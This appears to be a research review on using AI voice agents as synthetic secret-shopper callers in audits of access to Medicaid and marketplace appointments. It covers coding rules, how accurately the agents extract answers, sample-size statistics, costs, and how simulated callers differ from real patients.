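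Ordinary software can enforce limits on time and the number of attempts better than a language model, which cannot reliably track elapsed time. The model is more useful for working out what the scheduler meant.

### One request, several possible codes

Suppose a synthetic caller phones on Monday, February 1, 2027, and asks for a primary care appointment with Dr. Hall. The scheduler asks for a member ID. The caller replies that it doesn't have the card, offers to bring it to the visit and asks for the soonest date. The table shows how the result depends on the scheduler's next reply. Dr. Ortiz is another in-network primary care doctor at the same office.

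| Scheduler's reply | Code | Wait in business days | Result for the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won't give any date without the ID | O | None | Excluded; replace Dr. Hall |
| The office doesn't take the plan | L | None | Excluded; replace Dr. Hall |
| Dr. Hall can see the caller on March 9, and nobody sooner | A | 25 | Fails |
| Dr. Hall has March 9, but Dr. Ortiz has February 23 | B | 15 | Passes |
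| Dr. Hall takes no new patients, but Dr. Ortiz has February 23 | K | 15 | Passes |
| Dr. Hall is on leave, but Dr. Ortiz has February 23 | T | 15 | Passes |
| Dr. Hall takes no new patients, and the office offers no alternative or estimate | I | None | Fails |

The limit for primary care is 15 business days, which CMS counts from the day after the call, leaving out weekends and federal holidays. February 23 is the fifteenth business day because Presidents' Day falls on February 15. Software that ignored the holiday would count 16 days and record a failure. A calendar program should therefore count the days, and the language model should only extract the appointment date.

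The agent must also ask another question or two about network and location to find out whether Dr. Ortiz is an acceptable substitute. In its reporting instructions, CMS defines an equivalent provider as one in the same network, of the same specialty type and at the same practice location. A looser definition in its list of key terms can include someone who serves patients in the same area from another location. If Dr. Ortiz worked across town, the call would pass only under the looser definition.

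The CMS guidance uses some codes inconsistently. It excludes code U from the compliance rate, CMS's version of the offer rate, in one place but lists it as a passing code in another. A worked example uses code T for clinicians on leave whose offices offered no substitute, although the definitions assign those cases to code S. An agent with the whole document in its instructions could therefore code identical calls differently. The contractor has to settle such conflicts before the survey and give the same rules to any people who code calls for comparison.

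A single code can decide whether an insurer passes. In another worked example from CMS, an insurer needs 90% and passes with 102 compliant results among 113 clinicians, or 90.2%. One more failure would leave it with 101, or 89.4%. Thirty of the 102 passes came from appointments with equivalent providers. A caller who hung up after hearing that the listed doctor was unavailable would have missed most of those offers.

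An agent that gets stuck in phone trees does not directly lower the compliance rate, because the replacement rules substitute other clinicians for those it can't reach. But if the offices the agent has trouble reaching also have long waits, the insurer's compliance rate will be overstated.

Contractors must report the percentage of clinicians who were nonresponsive or ineligible, and that figure would rise if the agent often got stuck. But the figure excludes code O, so an agent that handled requests for a member ID badly could remove many offices without raising it. Contractors could show this by publishing the number of O codes separately for synthetic and human callers.

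### How accurately AI records answers

The NIH test measured how speech recognition errors affect the final data. Eight participants, mostly members of the research group, each took a 33-question health survey five times, answering as a different invented person each time. The average word error rate was 7.7%. This rate is the number of substituted, missing and extra words in the transcript divided by the number of words spoken.

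GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, then read each transcript five times, and the researchers kept its most common answer to each question. According to *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents*, 98% of the 1,320 answers were correct, which leaves about 26 errors. The speaker with the highest word error rate, 19.7%, still had 97.6% of answers recorded correctly, because many misheard words don't affect the answer. The questions called for a number or a choice from a list, which is easier to record than a scheduler's account of two doctors' calendars.

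Newer language models extract answers almost perfectly from correct transcripts. *FormBharo* (2026), a study of a voice agent that fills in forms in rural India, reports 99.79% accuracy for GPT-5.5 on such transcripts. On transcripts from real speech recognition, the best result was 98.94% with one recognition system and about 96% with each of two others. One weaker language model lost 35 percentage points on the same transcripts from which the best models achieved 98.94%. Accuracy therefore depends on how well the speech recognition system and language model work together, so an audit team would need to test the exact combination it planned to use.

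Small error rates add up over a call. If a call yields six pieces of information, each is correct 98% of the time and the errors are independent, all six will be correct in about 89% of calls. Many errors would not change the result, such as recording a four-day wait as five days when both are within the limit. But hearing "the thirteenth" as "the thirtieth" could turn a pass into a failure. Repeating the date back to the scheduler would catch many such errors, and it seems less odd from a patient than from a caller asking for a price.

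Names and long numbers are harder to extract correctly. Qamar and colleagues compared the values extracted by Infinitus's live system with values verified by human reviewers, using 9,456 calls to insurers between February and July 2024. The live system was wrong for 10.8% of the representatives' names, 12.9% of the call reference numbers and 9.8% of the patients' group numbers. In one typical error, "Sabrina" became "Rina". The researchers chose these fields because they needed the most corrections, so the system would probably make fewer errors with appointment dates. It could make similar errors with the name of a substitute clinician, which a contractor has to report with codes B, K and T.

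Infinitus also tested whether another model could catch the errors by reading the transcript after the call. A specially trained version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, struck the best balance between catching errors and approving correct values. It approved more than 99% of the correct values, which would save reviewers a lot of work, but about 8% of the names, 6% of the reference numbers and 4% of the group numbers it approved were wrong. A checker that works from the same faulty transcript can repeat the original mistake, so an audit would still need people to check some calls and correct for the errors they found.

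Kulkarni and colleagues, who work at two AI companies, tested whether models could find the evidence for each step in a call. Their benchmark has 50 real calls by AI agents to insurers and 1,000 artificial ones. Each transcript is divided into phases, such as the phone tree, the greeting, patient identification and the check on coverage, and the models had to mark where each phase began and ended, usually to the exact turn. On the real calls, the best model placed 72.7% of phases correctly but got every phase right in only two of the 50 calls (4%). This gap would be expected if a call has about ten phases, since 0.727 to the tenth power is about 0.04.

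A model can place the start of the greeting one turn too early and still record the right coverage, so this 4% is not the share of calls with a correct outcome. When the researchers supplied the correct boundaries, the best model correctly judged whether the representative and the agent had given all the required information in 88% of the real calls. The main results come from small models from 2024 and 2025, but larger models of the time were only modestly better at finding the phases.

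In a secret-shopper survey, the low score matters most when an insurer disputes a result, because the auditor then has to show where in the call the scheduler offered or refused an appointment. Software could make this easier by saving the relevant sentence with the code at the time of the call, so a reviewer doesn't have to search for it later.

The calls to insurers were about real patients, whose details the agents already had, and the agent in the NIH test only asked questions. None of these agents had to keep up a false identity, so the error rates do not measure how often a synthetic caller would invent a symptom or a birth date.

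## What automation adds in standardization, sample size and cost

Human secret shoppers differ in voice, manner and phrasing, and the staff who answer respond to those differences, so an audit's results depend partly on who made the calls. A synthetic caller would give researchers more control over these differences, and cheaper calls would let them contact more offices. No known audit of access to care has measured either benefit, so the evidence for them is indirect. It comes from audits by people, standard sampling formulas and the costs of other automated calls.

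### How staff respond to different callers

The study by Wilkinson and colleagues, in which pharmacy staff gave boys the wrong age limit for emergency contraception, covered 993 pharmacies in five US cities. *Contraception and abortion information and care in community pharmacy for adolescents*, a systematic review, lists the study's callers as two female physicians, two 17-year-old girls and two 17-year-old boys. According to Madson and colleagues, the three groups got similar answers when they asked whether a product was available that day (p = 0.34). But the physicians were more likely than the teenagers to speak with a pharmacist, be transferred to one or be put on hold (p < 0.01).

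The caller's identity therefore affected who came to the phone and what advice that person gave, but had no detectable effect on the answer to a simple question about stock. Staff have more discretion over an appointment request, because a scheduler can search harder for a slot or mention a cancellation when the caller makes a good impression.

With only two people in each group, it is hard to separate the effect of the group from the effect of the individuals. If one of the boys sounded unusually young, the effect of his voice would look like an effect of being male. *Oral emergency contraception practices of community pharmacies*, a study in Berlin, also used two callers, both women, and suggests that this may have averaged out differences between their voices, but two voices average out very little. The study also calls for further research on whether staff would advise men, older people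 or migrants differently.

Audits that vary the caller's language have found large differences in callers' success rates. In Connecticut, Spanish-speaking callers scheduled an appointment 16.7% of the time, compared with 26% for the whole sample, the National Health Law Program reports. The gap with other callers was wider still, because the whole sample includes the Spanish speakers. Offices told over a third of the Spanish speakers that they had no accommodation for them. Sampson, Navarro and colleagues (2009) found a similar pattern in calls to California pharmacies about emergency contraception for adolescents. At urban pharmacies, 57% of English speakers and 30% of Spanish speakers succeeded. At rural pharmacies, 17% of Spanish speakers did, even though those pharmacies were more likely to offer services in Spanish.

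Vargas Bustamante, Melgoza and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging language barriers*, measured waits for a first primary care appointment under Medicaid managed care. Twenty callers contacted offices whose directory entries listed a clinician who spoke Spanish or Mandarin. For 163 offices, the researchers obtained an appointment date in both English and one of the other languages:

| Metropolitan area | Pairs with Spanish | Wait in days, English / Spanish | Pairs with Mandarin | Wait in days, English / Mandarin |
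|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 32 | 21.7 / 25.4 | 22 | 16.7 / 30.7 |
| Houston | 32 | 7.7 / 15.0 | 20 | 5.3 / 7.8 |
| New York | 36 | 26.5 / 24.3 | 21 | 14.5 / 12.7 |

These averages have no margins of error, and the calls differed in more than language. Only three of the 20 callers spoke Mandarin, so the 63 Mandarin calls reflect at most three voices. The Spanish or Mandarin call always came first and the English call at least two weeks later, so any change in the offices' calendars in between would look like an effect of language. The Spanish and Mandarin speakers also asked about a bilingual clinician or an interpreter. The sample of pairs includes only offices that gave both callers an appointment (163 of the 736 selected), so it leaves out any office that accepted the English speaker and turned the other caller away.

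With a synthetic caller, a shortage of bilingual staff need not limit an audit to a few voices. The agent that Kern Family Health Care, a Medicaid plan in California, uses to call its members speaks more than 30 languages, according to KFF Health News. The software could also choose at random which language to use first. But if its speech recognition worked less well in Mandarin than in English, the extra failed calls would look like poorer access for Mandarin speakers.

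### Changing only the insurance

In the social sciences, an audit study is a field experiment in which researchers randomize one or more characteristics of the people they send out. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, takes this definition from the sociologist Gaddis and cites a well-known study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements with similar fictitious résumés, some with white-sounding names and some with Black-sounding names. Those with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to get a callback.

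A voice agent brings a telephone audit closer to the precision of a résumé experiment, in which researchers can print the same résumé twice and change only the name. Human callers can't match that precision, because nobody says a sentence exactly the same way twice. A caller who expects offices to reject Medicaid may also sound more hesitant when mentioning it.

For paired calls, the software would create two versions of one persona that differ only in the name of the insurance plan. It would choose at random which version calls each office first, then wait the usual two weeks or more before the other call. Both calls would use the same voice, speaking speed, background sound and opening sentence. The researchers would compare the two answers from each office, so permanent differences between offices, such as size or location, would cancel out.

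Reusing a voice makes it more likely that a receptionist will recognize the caller. Researchers could instead use two voices and swap them between offices. At half the offices, they would use voice A for the Medicaid caller and voice B for the privately insured caller, and at the other half they would do the reverse. If staff preferred voice A, both types of caller would benefit equally, and the average gap between them would not change. *Population Geography and Emergency Contraception Access in Louisiana* describes a related design with human callers, in which a man and a woman each called the same 182 pharmacies. The two either both posed as adolescents or both posed as physicians, so the caller's sex varied while the role stayed the same.

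An agent can keep its wording the same across calls only until schedulers respond differently. A scheduler who hears "Medicaid" may ask which managed care plan the patient has, and the agent must then give an answer that the private-insurance call didn't require. Researchers should keep such differences in the results, because a real Medicaid patient would face the same questions. They should prevent differences caused by the agent itself. A language model can phrase the same request in several ways, so the key sentences should be fixed text. Researchers should also use the same prompts and the same versions of the model and voice throughout.

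Madson and colleagues warn that a rigid protocol can suppress the spontaneity of ordinary conversation and produce results that poorly reflect normal business. They also note that callers may differ on subjective ratings, such as whether an employee greeted them "kindly". A single model would rate calls more uniformly, but if it misclassified brisk speech as rude, it would do so throughout the audit.

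### A single voice is a sample of one

An audit that makes 10,000 calls in the same voice measures very precisely how offices treat that voice, but it is much weaker evidence of how they treat patients in general. Matt Cortland tried several accents before he chose a Northern Irish voice for his Guinness price index, according to the Laois Nationalist's *AI chatbot discovers Laois is cheapest on average for pint of Guinness*. The voice probably has little effect on the price a pub quotes, but it could affect whether an office offers an appointment, so health care auditors would have to sample voices as well as offices.

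Statisticians express the cost of using few callers as a design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of calls per caller, and r, the intraclass correlation, measures how much more alike one caller's results are than results from different callers. The effective number of calls is the total number divided by the design effect. It is the number of independent calls that would provide the same amount of information.

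Suppose ten people make 100 calls each, and the correlation between results from the same caller, r, is 0.02. The design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98, so the 1,000 calls give about as much precision as 336 independent calls. An r of 0.02 is a modest caller effect. If the average offer rate is 50%, callers' underlying rates typically differ from that average by about seven percentage points.

*Availability of Oral Emergency Contraception in German Community Pharmacies*, for example, randomly assigned 392 pharmacies to six callers, with 65 or 66 each. Random assignment kept any one caller from getting the easier pharmacies, but it did not make the six callers representative of all customers. If r were also 0.02 in this study, the 392 calls would give about as much precision as 171 independent calls, and the margin of error for a result near 50% would grow from 5 percentage points to about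 7.5.

The same formula shows how much the number of voices affects the margin of error in an audit of 10,000 calls. The margins below assume a 50% offer rate, a 95% confidence level, and synthetic voices whose effects vary as much as those of the ten human callers in the example.

| Voices | Calls per voice | Effective number of calls | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 50 | ±14 points |
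| 10 | 1,000 | 477 | ±4.5 points |
| 100 | 100 | 3,356 | ±1.7 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8,475 | ±1.1 points |

On these assumptions, researchers would learn more about patients in general from ten people making 1,000 calls than from one synthetic voice making 10,000. More calls with the same voice would hardly help, because the effective number of calls cannot exceed the number of voices divided by r, or 50 for a single voice.

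The penalty is smaller for paired calls. If the same voice makes both calls to an office, any general advantage it has applies to both insurance plans and drops out of the comparison. The gap between the plans may still depend on the voice, for example if staff are more suspicious of Medicaid when the caller sounds young. No known health-care audit has measured r for synthetic voices, in either single or paired calls.

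Choosing the voices also takes work, because a vendor's catalog is not a random sample of patients and voices with some accents may sound less natural than others. An audit of accents couldn't then separate the effect of the accent from the effect of poor speech synthesis. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) reports a test of 58 English-language voices with different accents and pitches, generated with tools from Speechify and ElevenLabs. Listeners, 250 of whom remained after exclusions, rated each voice's quality and identified its accent. An audit team could run a similar test beforehand and keep only voices of similar quality whose accents listeners recognize. Different voices would still share the phrasing and behavior of the language model behind them, so the team might need to vary the model too.

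### The federal sample size

For the marketplace surveys, CMS wants a margin of error of five percentage points, with 95% confidence, when the expected compliance rate is 90%. In a very large network, the standard formula gives:

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² = 138

The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, in which 95% of values lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the mean. The product 0.9 × 0.1 measures how much a yes-or-no result varies when 90% of the answers are yes. If the expected rate were 50%, the product would be 0.25 and the sample would have to be 385.

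Small networks need fewer calls because each one covers a larger share of the clinicians. For a network of N clinicians, the finite population correction reduces the sample to n / (1 + (n − 1)/N). With 110 clinicians, this gives 138 / (1 + 137/110), or about 61.5, which rounds up to 62. CMS doesn't print the formula, but its table of minimum samples has the same numbers:

| Clinicians of one type in the network | Minimum sample |
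|---|---|
| 10 | 10 |
| 101–110 | 62 |
| 501–600 | 113 |
| 1,001–2,000 | 130 |
| 10,001–50,000 | 138 |

The contractor surveys this number of clinicians separately for primary care and behavioral health. The number counts only completed surveys of eligible clinicians, so the contractor will make more calls than that.

A margin of five points is wide for a test with a pass mark of 90%. With 138 results, an insurer needs at least 125 passes. An insurer with a true compliance rate of 92% will fail by chance about 21% of the time, and one with a true rate of 88% will pass about as often. With ten times as many results, both risks fall to roughly 1% or less, but only a very large network has that many clinicians to call.

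The formula is also valid only if the results are independent. If two people made 69 calls each and the correlation between results from the same caller (r) were 0.02, the 138 results would be only as precise as 58 independent ones, and the margin of error would be nearly eight percentage points. Centralized scheduling has a similar effect, because one employee's habits could determine several results.

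### What more calls can detect

Comparing two groups takes many more calls than estimating one rate. Researchers usually choose a sample that gives them an 80% chance, known as 80% power, of detecting a difference of a given size at the usual 5% significance level. If the groups' true offer rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of offices needed in each group is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

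The 0.84 provides the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, halving the difference roughly quadruples the sample:

| True offer rates | Offices per group | Offices in total |
|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 91 | 182 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 770 |
| 55% and 50% | about 1,560 | about 3,120 |
| 52% and 50% | about 9,800 | about 19,600 |

A small team of human callers could detect a ten-point gap in access between Medicaid and private insurance, but few research groups could afford human callers for the much larger sample needed to detect a two-point gap.

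Paired calls can reduce these numbers, because only offices that give different answers to the two callers contribute to the gap. Suppose 20% of offices accept only the privately insured caller and 10% accept only the Medicaid caller. Detecting that ten-point gap takes about 233 offices, or 466 calls, compared with 770 calls for separate groups. If an office's two answers were unrelated, pairing would not reduce the number of calls.

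Waiting times vary widely between offices, so measuring them also takes large samples. Suppose the difference between an office's two waits in the study by Vargas Bustamante and colleagues had a standard deviation of 20 days. The 32 English–Spanish pairs in Los Angeles would then have a margin of error of about seven days, almost twice the 3.7-day gap that the callers found. Reducing the margin to three days would take about 170 pairs.

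Larger samples would let auditors study particular places and groups. Pennsylvania has 67 counties, and estimating each county's offer rate to within ten percentage points would take calls to up to 97 offices per county, or up to about 6,500 in all. Auditors could also compare insurers, languages or times of day. The National Health Law Program reports that some surveys are too small to give a valid picture of access. It also reports that Kentucky has changed the focus of its surveys every year since 2019, which gives a broad view of its networks but makes it hard to see whether any one kind of care has improved. With cheaper calls, a state could survey the same specialties every year and still add new ones.

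Some local questions will remain hard to answer. If a rural county has only six psychiatrists, auditors can call all six but can't enlarge the sample. Those calls are enough to describe access on the day they were made, but not to show whether Medicaid patients generally do worse in such counties. Auditors would have to combine similar counties or repeat the survey over time to show that.

Testing whether a gap differs between two places takes an even larger sample. If offer rates are near 50%, detecting a ten-point difference between the insurance gaps in two regions takes about 785 offices for each type of insurance in each region, or some 3,140 in all. That is four times as many as detecting a ten-point gap overall. Testing many places also produces false alarms. If the 67 counties were all the same and the auditors compared each with the state average at the 5% level, they would expect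 about three to stand out by chance. They should name the main comparisons before making any calls, and repeat the survey in counties that stand out unexpectedly.

### Errors that remain in a large sample

A larger sample reduces random error, which pushes results up in some samples and down in others, but it doesn't reduce bias, which pushes them in the same direction every time. Suppose the true offer rate is 50%, but a synthetic caller handles some questions badly and gets offers from only 45% of offices. With 10,000 independent calls, the margin of error would be about one point, so the audit would report a range of about 44% to 46%, which excludes the true rate.

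Statisticians often measure total error as the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error. On this measure, those 10,000 calls with a five-point bias are about as accurate as 100 unbiased calls. If offices noticed that the caller was a machine and treated it differently, that would be one source of such bias.

Paired calls remove the bias only if it affects both plans equally. If Medicaid callers face more questions about eligibility and the agent handles those questions badly, it will lose more Medicaid appointments than private ones, and the gap in access will look larger than it is. Leybzon and colleagues cite research in which 24% of respondents broke off surveys conducted by interactive voice response, an older automated system, compared with 2% for human interviewers. Modern voice agents are much better at conversation, but data will still be missing for any office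 that hangs up early, and calling thousands of similar offices would only add more missing data.

Auditors' definitions can affect the results more than the size of the sample does. In a 2023 survey of dental providers, Iowa reported that callers succeeded in scheduling appointments 21.6% of the time. The National Health Law Program recalculated the rate from the same calls and got 18.5% by counting all 334 sampled providers instead of the 287 that callers reached. The rate would have been 55% under the method used in an Oregon survey, which calculated compliance from only 251 of the 2,573 providers in its sample. Even if the calls were automated, a regulator would still have to decide which of these rates to use.

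### What the calls cost

The largest cost comparison comes from Kern Family Health Care, which uses its AI agent to remind members to renew their Medicaid coverage. According to KFF Health News, the plan has spent about $370,000 on the software, which has made more than 800,000 calls to its 387,000 members since late 2025. The plan estimates that making those calls with staff would have cost $2.4 million and taken 40 full-time workers. That is no more than 46 cents a call for the software and $3 for staff.

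The $2.4 million is the plan's own estimate of what it would have spent, not a result from a trial with human callers. The estimate also implies an average of 20,000 calls per worker. Even over a full working year, each worker would have to complete a call about every six minutes, including notes and breaks, so many of the calls must be short or go unanswered.

Calls to members are easier than audit calls in most respects. The plan already has the member's details, and the agent can state its real purpose. Members have a reason to listen because they could lose their coverage. The agent can call again if a member doesn't answer. Existing staff take over the harder parts of the process. An audit agent lacks most of these advantages, and unanswered calls can distort the audit's results.

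*Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents* reports a lower cost for the health survey test at the US National Institutes of Health. The total was $30.15, or about 75 cents for each of the 40 surveys, with $23.92 going to the telephone platform and the rest to the language model. This does not include the researchers' time. If a platform charges by the minute, long holds would raise the cost of an audit call well above 75 cents. The calls for the Guinness index cost only about 7 cents each, but they were very short.

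For human callers, a rough estimate can start from a wage that CMS uses in its budgeting. CMS's *Medicaid Managed Care and Supporting Regulations*, a filing on the cost of the new Medicaid rules, values an office clerk's time at $39.56 an hour, including benefits and overhead. At ten minutes a call, that is about $6.60. If automated calls cost 75 cents, the saving depends heavily on the size of the audit:

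| Hypothetical audit | Calls | Human callers | Synthetic caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace survey of one large network, two calls per clinician | 552 | $3,600 | $400 |
| Search for a two-point gap, one call per office | 19,600 | $129,000 | $15,000 |

Automating the marketplace survey would save about $3,200, before the costs of building the agent, piloting the script and having people check the results. This saving is a weak reason for one insurer to automate a survey of the minimum size. It grows if a contractor can reuse the same agent for many insurers, or if CMS extends the surveys to specialists, as Forvis Mazars says it plans to. The case for automation is strongest for audits that need tens of thousands of calls, most of which nobody would make by hand.

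Some costs stay the same whoever makes the calls. CMS estimates that each state will spend 110 staff hours in the first year, and 65 in each later year, on hiring and managing a contractor for the Medicaid secret-shopper surveys and analyzing the results. At the agency's wage rates, that comes to about $9,700 per state in the first year and $5,700 a year after that, excluding the contractor's fee. The federal government may pay up to 75% of the cost when a state conducts secret-shopper surveys as an optional part of its external quality reviews, according to the National Health Law Program. A state that received the full match and saved $100,000 by automating its calls would keep $25,000 of the savings.

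## Whether a synthetic caller behaves like a real patient

An audit is informative about patients only if offices treat the caller as they would treat those patients. If a synthetic caller is more polite, better prepared and less impatient than most patients, schedulers may try harder to help it. The audit will then overestimate how often patients are offered appointments, even if the caller records every call correctly and nobody suspects a machine.

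A caller can resemble a patient in what it says, such as the facts it volunteers and how much it seems to know about insurance. It can also sound like a patient in its voice, hesitation and timing. And it can persist or give up as a patient would when waiting on hold, calling back, or pressing for a date after a refusal. An agent can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might speak in a convincing voice but wait on hold far longer than a patient would.

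No known study has compared synthetic callers with real patients on calls to medical offices. The evidence comes from people who posed as patients, and from experiments in which language models played customers or patients.

### What callers meet at Medicaid offices

*A qualitative mystery shopper study* (Melgoza, Ismail and colleagues, 2025) describes what a caller has to deal with. Between April 8 and 26, 2024, two bilingual researchers listened to live calls from the study of Medicaid waits by Vargas Bustamante and colleagues. They transcribed the calls in real time because some states prohibit recording without everyone's consent. Callers scheduled an appointment in 31 of 66 English calls (47%) and 18 of 63 Spanish calls (29%).

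The 18-point gap in success rates between English and Spanish calls has a margin of error of about 16 points because there were so few calls. Most of the gap comes from Los Angeles, where 17 of 34 English calls and 6 of 26 Spanish calls succeeded. In Houston the rates were nearly equal, with 5 of 15 English calls and 8 of 27 Spanish calls succeeding. The failures also include wrong numbers and offices that didn't provide primary care, which have nothing to do with the caller's language.

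The transcripts are more useful than the totals. One Spanish-speaking caller asked twice for someone who spoke Spanish, was transferred twice and reached a voicemail. Receptionists told other callers to call back in the afternoon, and some hung up as soon as they heard the request. One receptionist apologized, brought an interpreter onto the line and asked for the caller's first name, while another suggested that the patient bring an interpreter to the visit. *Access challenges for patients with limited English proficiency*, a secret-shopper study of behavioral health clinics in California, also reports that some clinics hung up on Spanish-speaking callers.

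Insurance caused confusion on both sides. When one caller said "HealthNet through Medicaid", the receptionist answered that the office didn't accept Medi-Cal, California's name for Medicaid. Another receptionist couldn't find "Medicaid managed care" on the office's list of plans and had to ask a manager. Medicaid plans often print the name of a primary care doctor on the member's card, and many offices wanted their own doctor's name there before the visit. Some receptionists gave a date if the caller promised to have the name changed later, but others refused until the insurer had made the change.

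A synthetic caller could behave unlike a patient at any of these points. Because language models are trained on a great deal of text about Medicaid, the caller might explain that a Health Net plan can be a Medi-Cal plan and get an appointment that a confused patient would not. It might also accept a refusal politely where a desperate patient would argue. Developers give a persona a list of permitted facts, but this doesn't prevent either problem because the list covers the patient's details, not the model's general knowledge or manner.

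These transcripts are better evidence about receptionists than about patients. The callers were trained secret shoppers with a script on a computer screen, and Melgoza and colleagues mainly analyzed what the receptionists said. A real patient might have given up sooner or pushed harder for an appointment date.

### Simulated customers are easier to serve

The largest comparison of people with language models in a similar role comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people to play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. Each person typed messages to an AI service agent, and 31 language models then played the same customers with the same agent. The simulated customer corresponds to the synthetic caller in an audit, and the service agent corresponds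 to the scheduler.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a similar study with 18 retail tasks and participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Both studies found that the models were too polite:

| Measure | Study | People | Simulated customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | Zhou and colleagues | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | Seshadri and colleagues | 19.9% | 39.2% |
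| Short messages | Zhou and colleagues | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages with a question | Seshadri and colleagues | 9.8% | 18.8% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | Zhou and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Identifying details per message | Zhou and colleagues | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8b) |
| Tasks the service agent completed | Zhou and colleagues | 63.6% | up to 77.8% |

Zhou and colleagues say that simulated customers put the service agent in "easy mode". They tend to supply a name, email address and order number at once, whereas a person might say only that they need help with a return, so the agent has to ask for the rest. When something goes wrong, people sometimes complain that it is ridiculous, while simulated customers more often suggest another approach.

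The researchers combined behavior, task outcomes and ratings of the service into a score from 0 to 100. The best model scored 76.0, compared with 92.7 for separate groups of people measured against each other. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, models with stronger general ability did not reliably imitate customers more faithfully, so newer models can't be assumed to match the human score.

An audit could not correct for this by subtracting 14 points from its offer rate, because the participants were typing, playing a role themselves, and dealing with an AI agent instead of a receptionist. The agent succeeded less often with four models specially trained to imitate users or human conversation than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble with complex instructions. Simulation errors can therefore make a result too high or too low.

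Changing the model behind the synthetic caller can also change the result. Seshadri and colleagues kept the service agent the same and found that it completed 67.0% of retail tasks with one model as the customer and 75.9% with another. If receptionists' responses also varied with the caller's model, two contractors using different models could report different offer rates for the same network.

Evidence that prompting can make simulated users behave more like people is mixed. Zhou and colleagues added their findings to one model's instructions and tested it on 50 tasks. Some features moved closer to human behavior, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the mismatch somewhat for certain groups by telling simulated users to be less polite.

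The mismatch between simulated and real users varied by dialect. In the American part of the study by Seshadri and colleagues, the service agent completed 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Success rates with simulated users differed from those with real users by an average of 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. An audit that used one simulated personality for everyone could therefore represent some patients much less accurately than others.

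### Too much variety in words, too little in people

Simulated patients show some of the same faults. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models the doctor's lines from 21 transcripts of consultations about respiratory illness and had them answer as the patient. This produced 1,095 pairs of human and machine replies for each model.

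The human replies averaged 12.9 words. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close, at 11.8 and 13.2, but three other models averaged between 36 and 41 words and one averaged almost 90. All ten models had a more varied vocabulary than the people, kept closer to the doctor's question and used fewer interjections such as "um". No model was the most human-like on every measure.

The humans in those transcripts were resident doctors acting as patients. Real patients may ramble more and know less medicine, so the gap between models and real patients could be larger than the measured gap. *State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) identifies oversharing and too little variety in behavior as the most common problems with simulated patients.

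Too little variety is a problem even if the average is right, because a model can match the average message length and still leave out people who answer in two words. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated and human users wrote about the same number of words per message, but Zhou and colleagues found that one model almost never wrote a short message. In coding and writing tasks, *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the range of behavior in real users and in 24 simulators. Combining pairs of simulators with different habits was a first step toward narrowing that gap. An audit team could similarly give its callers several personalities, as well as varying the voice and the model.

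There is less evidence on how simulated patients' knowledge compares with that of real patients. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes a patient simulator that checks each draft reply for eleven faults, including knowing more than a patient plausibly would and cooperating too readily. No known experiment has measured whether a simulated patient understands insurance terms better than real patients do.

Two studies support a more favorable view. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues showed 50 psychology students written dialogues with a doctor, half with human replies and half with replies from GPT-4o. The students correctly identified 42% of the GPT-4o dialogues and 81% of the human ones, so they called real people human more often than they called GPT-4o human. A hint about formal wording and missing filler words raised the share of GPT-4o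 dialogues they identified from 32% to 52%.

Two experts also found false or invented statements in 2.8% of the machine's replies. If these errors were independent, about a quarter of calls with ten of its replies would contain at least one.

In *VoiceAgentEval*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), several of whom work for the Chinese delivery company Meituan, report even closer results for a simulator of people receiving business calls. Its dialogues scored 8.27 out of 9 for human-likeness, compared with 8.50 for real ones, and won 86 of 150 side-by-side comparisons. The simulator includes hesitant and resistant personalities, which partly addresses the complaint about uniformity. But the researchers built the first personalities from the five real dialogues that scored best for qualities such as completeness and logical consistency, and many patients' calls would score badly on both.

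It is easier to pass for human than to resemble the patients being studied. A retired insurance clerk would pass for human on any call but would be a poor stand-in for a typical new Medicaid member. An audit needs callers whom offices would treat like that member.

### Hesitation, interruption and timing

A model that writes like a patient may not sound like one in conversation. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?* compares transcripts of real telephone conversations with conversations written by language models. Speakers in the models' conversations echoed each other's words and sentence patterns more than people did. Several kinds of echoing increased as the models' conversations went on, whereas people tended to echo each other less over time. The models also misused small words such as "so" and "well", according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Why ChatGPT is bad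 at imitating people* (2025). NTNU, the Norwegian university involved in the study, reports that the models included ChatGPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, so the findings may not apply to current models.

Developers have tried to add the missing features. *τ-Voice* (2026), a test for voice agents, uses a simulated caller with background noise, telephone-quality sound, coughs and phrases such as "hold on". In *Prompts versus Rules*, Wang, Khasanova and colleagues (2026) tested how this caller and several others behaved. In 20 conversations, the τ-Voice caller interrupted 219 times during the other speaker's 346 turns and gave only 13 listening responses such as "mm-hmm". A receptionist might find such a caller rude, so a bad imitation of natural speech could lower the offer rate, while excess politeness could raise it.

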